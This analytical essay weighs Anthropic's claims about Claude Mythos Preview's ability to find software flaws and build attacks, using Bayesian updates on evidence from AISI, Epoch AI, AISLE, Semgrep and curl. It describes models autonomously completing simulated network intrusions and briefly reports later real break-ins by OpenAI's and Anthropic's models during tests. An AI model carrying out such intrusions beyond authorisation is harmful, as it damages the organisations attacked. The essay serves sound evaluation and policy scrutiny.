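The announcement made four claims that need different kinds of evidence. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) provided most of the technical detail on Anthropic's behalf.

| Claim | Evidence on 7 April | Could outsiders check it that day? |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws | A few repaired examples, and a review of 198 reports by contractors | Only the repaired examples |
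| AI models can now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at this work | Flaws that people had missed for up to 27 years; staff without security training who obtained working attacks overnight | No, because Anthropic reported no contest with human experts |
| Mythos was a leap beyond earlier models | 181 working attacks on flaws in the Firefox browser, compared with two by Claude Opus 4.6 in several hundred attempts | Only the Opus half |
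| General release would be dangerous | An argument that the consequences "could be severe" | No, because Anthropic didn't say how much harm to expect or by when |

Anthropic had a good reason to withhold most of the evidence, because maintainers had repaired fewer than 1% of the flaws and details of the rest would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues published 15 cryptographic fingerprints of reports and attacks, and promised to reveal each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers. A fingerprint can show that Anthropic held a particular file in April. But 15 files can't support a claim about thousands of flaws, and Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that the files could be empty.

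### The doubts and Anthropic's answers

LeCun dismissed the alarm over Mythos, but he had also rejected Anthropic's warning about an AI-run cyberattack the year before, so his reaction is weak evidence about this model. Marcus objected that the model was roughly where existing trends would have put it, a claim that is easier to test. Others suggested that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve Mythos to everyone and was presenting a shortage as caution. AISLE, a start-up that sells AI tools for finding software flaws, argued that much smaller models could find the same flaws.

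Some outsiders accepted the restriction. Willison (2026), an independent software developer, approved of it on the first day in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

Anthropic had conceded part of AISLE's point in advance. Carlini and colleagues advised companies without access to Mythos to use Opus 4.6 or a competitor's model, because these were already "extremely competent at finding vulnerabilities", though much worse at building attacks. On 22 May, *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) described Mythos's skill at building attacks as one of Anthropic's main reasons for restricting it. Anthropic's case for the restriction therefore depended mostly on that skill, while AISLE was mostly arguing about finding vulnerabilities.

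The rest of this section starts each claim at a probability of 50% and updates it by Bayes' rule. The likelihood ratios are the writer's judgements, and a reader who disagrees can substitute others. Several testers examined the same model, so their results partly repeat each other, and the ratios for later results are lower to allow for this. A claim counts as supported if it ends above 80%, overstated if below 20%, and unresolved in between.

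### Thousands of serious flaws

Contractors gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of the 198 reports they reviewed, and a rating within one level of the model's in 98%. If the 198 were a random sample, the true rate of exact agreement would probably lie between 84% and 93%. But Anthropic hired the contractors, and its practice was to send them the most severe findings first, so the sample may not represent the model's other findings.

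Carlini and colleagues said they could not be certain how severe the unreviewed flaws were, but that there would be thousands of serious ones if the results held. The announcement published the same day stated as fact that there were thousands. The review warrants a likelihood ratio of about 2, which would raise a 50% belief in the claim to 67%.

The best-known rebuttal came from the curl project, which makes a free data-transfer tool that runs on billions of devices. Daniel Stenberg, its founder and lead developer, accepted an offer from someone with access to Mythos to scan curl's code. The report arrived on 6 May and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Curl's security team accepted one, at low severity, and judged that three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug. Stenberg's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) describes decades of security work on curl's code, so a model could find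 very few flaws there even if it found thousands elsewhere. A ratio of 0.6 seems fair, which lowers belief to 55%.

Maintainers of larger programs had more to report. Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in Firefox in April and attributed 271 of them to Mythos. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined public records of high-severity and critical flaws at 21 notable organisations. The number of these flaws was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Other models and higher spending may explain some of the increase, but the increase would be surprising if most of Anthropic's findings had been worthless. With a likelihood ratio of 5, belief rises to 86%.

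The verdict is supported, although the exact number is still Anthropic's own estimate.

### Better than all but the best experts

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published the first independent tests in April. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete the attack, doing so in three of ten attempts, and it averaged 22 steps per attempt.

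The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended company. Mythos failed to complete a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment. These results warrant a ratio of 2, which raises belief to 67%.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the model, tested in May, finished the corporate network in six of ten attempts and the industrial one in three of ten. It also solved each of AISI's six longest tasks on every attempt, and each of those tasks would take experts more than eight hours. METR put an early version's time horizon on software tasks at 16 hours or more, the most its tests can reliably measure. Together these results contribute a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which brings the belief to 75%.

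According to Epoch AI, Mozilla considered Mythos as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no new kinds of flaw. Mozilla had received free use of the model, so its praise gets a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, which raises belief to 82%.

The evidence from curl again points the other way. By late May the project had twelve confirmed vulnerabilities awaiting its next release, one of which came from the Mythos scan. Most of the others presumably came from outside researchers, many of whom use AI tools. That suggests a skilled person with an ordinary model can still find vulnerabilities that Mythos misses in one scan. A ratio of 0.5 lowers belief to 69%.

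Anthropic's comparison of Mythos with the most skilled humans remains unresolved. AISI's figures for human experts measure how long a task would take them, not how many flaws they would find if they searched the same code as Mythos. Anthropic also does not define who counts as one of the most skilled humans, or say whether they may use AI.

### Better than other models

AISLE's argument rests on a test that its founder, Fort, describes in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. He gave eight small or cheap models the piece of code containing a FreeBSD operating system flaw that Anthropic had showcased, and all eight spotted it. Only one of eight fully explained a subtler flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD. Fort acknowledged that the test didn't show that these models could find a flaw in a whole program, or attack it, by themselves.

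Handing a model the right piece of code removes much of the difficulty. A commenter on the thread *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared it to telling a needle from a single straw. The small models also produced many false alarms. After a reader raised the issue, Fort tested six models on the FreeBSD code before and after its repair, running each model three times on each version. They reported a flaw in all 18 runs on the faulty code and in 12 of 18 on the repaired code, so an alarm was only 1.5 times as likely when the flaw was present. At those rates, if one piece of code in a thousand had a flaw, the models would raise about 666 false alarms for every real one.

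However, one of the six models made no mistakes, and Fort argues that a good surrounding system can filter out the other models' errors. AISLE sells such a system. Its *System Over Model* describes a later test of six models inside a full scanner, in which some very small models did surprisingly well.

Semgrep, which makes code-scanning software, got the opposite result. It asked Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and other models to find vulnerabilities in the files that contained the two showcased flaws, and none of them found either. But the OpenBSD flaw was the most critical one Mythos found in about a thousand runs on that system, which cost Anthropic just under $20,000. A few failures by another model therefore don't show that it would fail with the same budget.

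Stenberg's experience with curl came closer to a comparison on real software. Over eight to ten months, earlier AI tools, including AISLE's and OpenAI's, had led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl, perhaps a dozen of them for confirmed vulnerabilities. He concluded that the excitement about Mythos was "primarily marketing", though he cautioned that curl was only one program and that the earlier tools had easier flaws to find. He also said the surge in good AI-assisted reports began around March, a month before Anthropic's announcement.

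AISLE then searched code that Mythos had already scanned. Fort says it found six more vulnerabilities in curl, and AISLE claims three more in FreeBSD. Mythos had likewise found its curl flaw after AISLE's scans, so a second search seems to find flaws that the first missed, whichever tool goes first.

A competitor soon caught up on some tests. On 30 April Willison noted that AISI had found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos, and that anyone could already use GPT-5.5. Schneier (2026) made the same point in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*. A chart reproduced by The Decoder shows both models averaging about 22 steps on the corporate network. GPT-5.5 completed the network in three of ten attempts and the newer version of Mythos in six of ten, but two equally good models would differ by at least that much by chance about a quarter of the time.

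Epoch AI's review in June explained much of the disagreement. Some comparisons had used an early version of Mythos that was weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners, and others had used tests on which both models scored near the maximum. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, which mostly measure how well models build attacks. It estimated that the partners' version was seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, while GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

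Epoch AI could not tell how much better Mythos was at finding flaws, because the partners had also started spending far more on the search. It thought the model's practical advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and judged severity better. Each cell in the table gives the likelihood ratio and the resulting belief.

| Evidence | Mythos was a leap in finding flaws | Mythos was a leap in building attacks |
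|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50% | 50% |
| Anthropic's own comparisons | 1.5, 60% | 3, 75% |
| AISLE's tests of small models | 0.8, 55% | 1, 75% |
| Semgrep's test | 1.3, 61% | 1, 75% |
| AISI's April tests (Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps) | 1, 61% | 1.5, 82% |
| GPT-5.5's similar results | 1, 61% | 0.4, 64% |
| The curl scan | 0.4, 38% | 1, 64% |
| AISI's tests of the newer version | 1, 38% | 1.5, 73% |
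| Epoch AI's review, including the rise in recorded flaws | 1.5, 48% | 4, 92% |
| AISLE's further finds | 0.8, 43% | 1, 92% |
| Verdict | Unresolved | Supported |

Marcus's argument about the trend holds up for software in general but not for hacking. AISI calculated from METR's data that the length of software tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.2 months before Mythos, and that including Mythos shortened the doubling time only to 4 months. On AISI's own hacking tasks, both Mythos and GPT-5.5 were well above the earlier trend of doubling every 4.7 months. AISI could not yet tell whether this was an isolated jump or a new, faster trend.

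### Dangerous to release

A company short of computing power loses little by withholding a model, so Anthropic might have restricted Mythos even if it were harmless. Mythos was expensive. Once their free credits ran out, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, which Fort describes as several times the price of Opus 4.6.

The shortage theory has weaknesses, though. Anthropic could have rationed Mythos by price instead, and giving away up to $100 million of use would be odd for a company with no spare capacity, although the credits cost Anthropic less than their face value because it set the price. But about 50 companies would use much less than the whole public, so a shortage may have been one of several reasons. The restriction gets a ratio of 1.3, which gives a belief of 57%.

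AISI's tests support Anthropic's concern about small, poorly defended organisations. Mythos could attack such an organisation's network without human help once someone gave it access. A likelihood ratio of 1.5 raises belief to 66%.

The general release of GPT-5.5 was the closest thing to an experiment. Anthropic had predicted in April that such capabilities would soon spread, and they did in about three weeks. Epoch AI observed in June that no cyber catastrophe had followed. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) quotes the security expert Phil Venables as saying that companies without Mythos had found plenty of flaws by running ordinary models on their code.

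Wider access to capable models did strain maintainers. By late May, curl was receiving more than one security report a day, twice the 2025 rate, and Stenberg worried about his colleagues' health. But the reports led to fixes, and curl had recorded no high-severity flaw since October 2023.

GPT-5.5 is an imperfect substitute for Mythos because it was weaker at building attacks, the capability that worried Anthropic most. Criminals may also take months to exploit a new tool, and victims don't always notice or report a break-in. The absence of a catastrophe by June therefore gets a ratio of 0.6, which lowers belief to 54%.

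AISI's simulations had left open whether AI could break into real organisations. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, which came to light from July onwards, showed that it could. But they involved the developers' own tests and some newer models, so they don't show what criminals would have done with Mythos in April. A ratio of 1.5 raises belief to 64%.

Anthropic released a successor, Mythos 5, in June. On 6 October it expanded its programme for security professionals. They can now apply for one of three levels of access to its most capable models, with fewer blocks on hacking requests. Because Anthropic still vets the people who get these capabilities, the programme doesn't test what would happen if everyone had them.

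Epoch AI thought that if the model were widely available, companies would probably have to fix security flaws much faster to avoid a large increase in successful attacks. This forecast is reasonable but untested.

### What Anthropic could have published on the first day

Anthropic could have supported its claim of thousands of flaws without making them public. It could have published one fingerprint of the complete list, with the model's severity rating for each flaw, and then let AISI choose 200 at random for reviewers whom Anthropic did not hire. Those reviewers could have reported how many flaws were real and how many ratings were right. Outsiders could have used the results to estimate the share of real flaws and correct ratings in the whole list to within a few percentage points.

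Settling the argument with AISLE required a comparison on equal terms. Anthropic could have given Opus 4.6 and a competitor's best model the same code and instructions, and the same $20,000 it spent on OpenBSD, then reported the confirmed flaws and false alarms from each. It had made such a comparison for attacks on Firefox, and later evidence supported that claim better than its others. A similar comparison for finding flaws could have settled in April a question that Epoch AI still could not answer in June.

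AISI says it ran its first tests before deployment, so Anthropic could have asked it to publish the results alongside the announcement. Both organisations could have stated which version they had tested, which would have prevented some of the confusion over GPT-5.5. Anthropic could also have invited a few sceptical maintainers to scan their own software beforehand and publish their findings. Stenberg had accepted an offer of access, but weeks of delay pushed his result to a month after the announcement.

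Anthropic could have answered the suspicion about computing power by saying how many customers it could serve and letting an auditor confirm the number. It could also have named the safeguards that would let it lift the restriction and the test they would have to pass. It said only that it needed to make progress on safeguards and would try new ones on a less dangerous model first.

Anthropic needed to support its claim about danger with a forecast that could prove wrong. For example, it could have predicted that the number of successful attacks through newly discovered flaws would double within six months if a model with a certain score on a named test went on general sale without new safeguards. People could still have disputed the result, because attack statistics are incomplete. But when GPT-5.5 went on sale three weeks later, both sides would have known which statistics to track.
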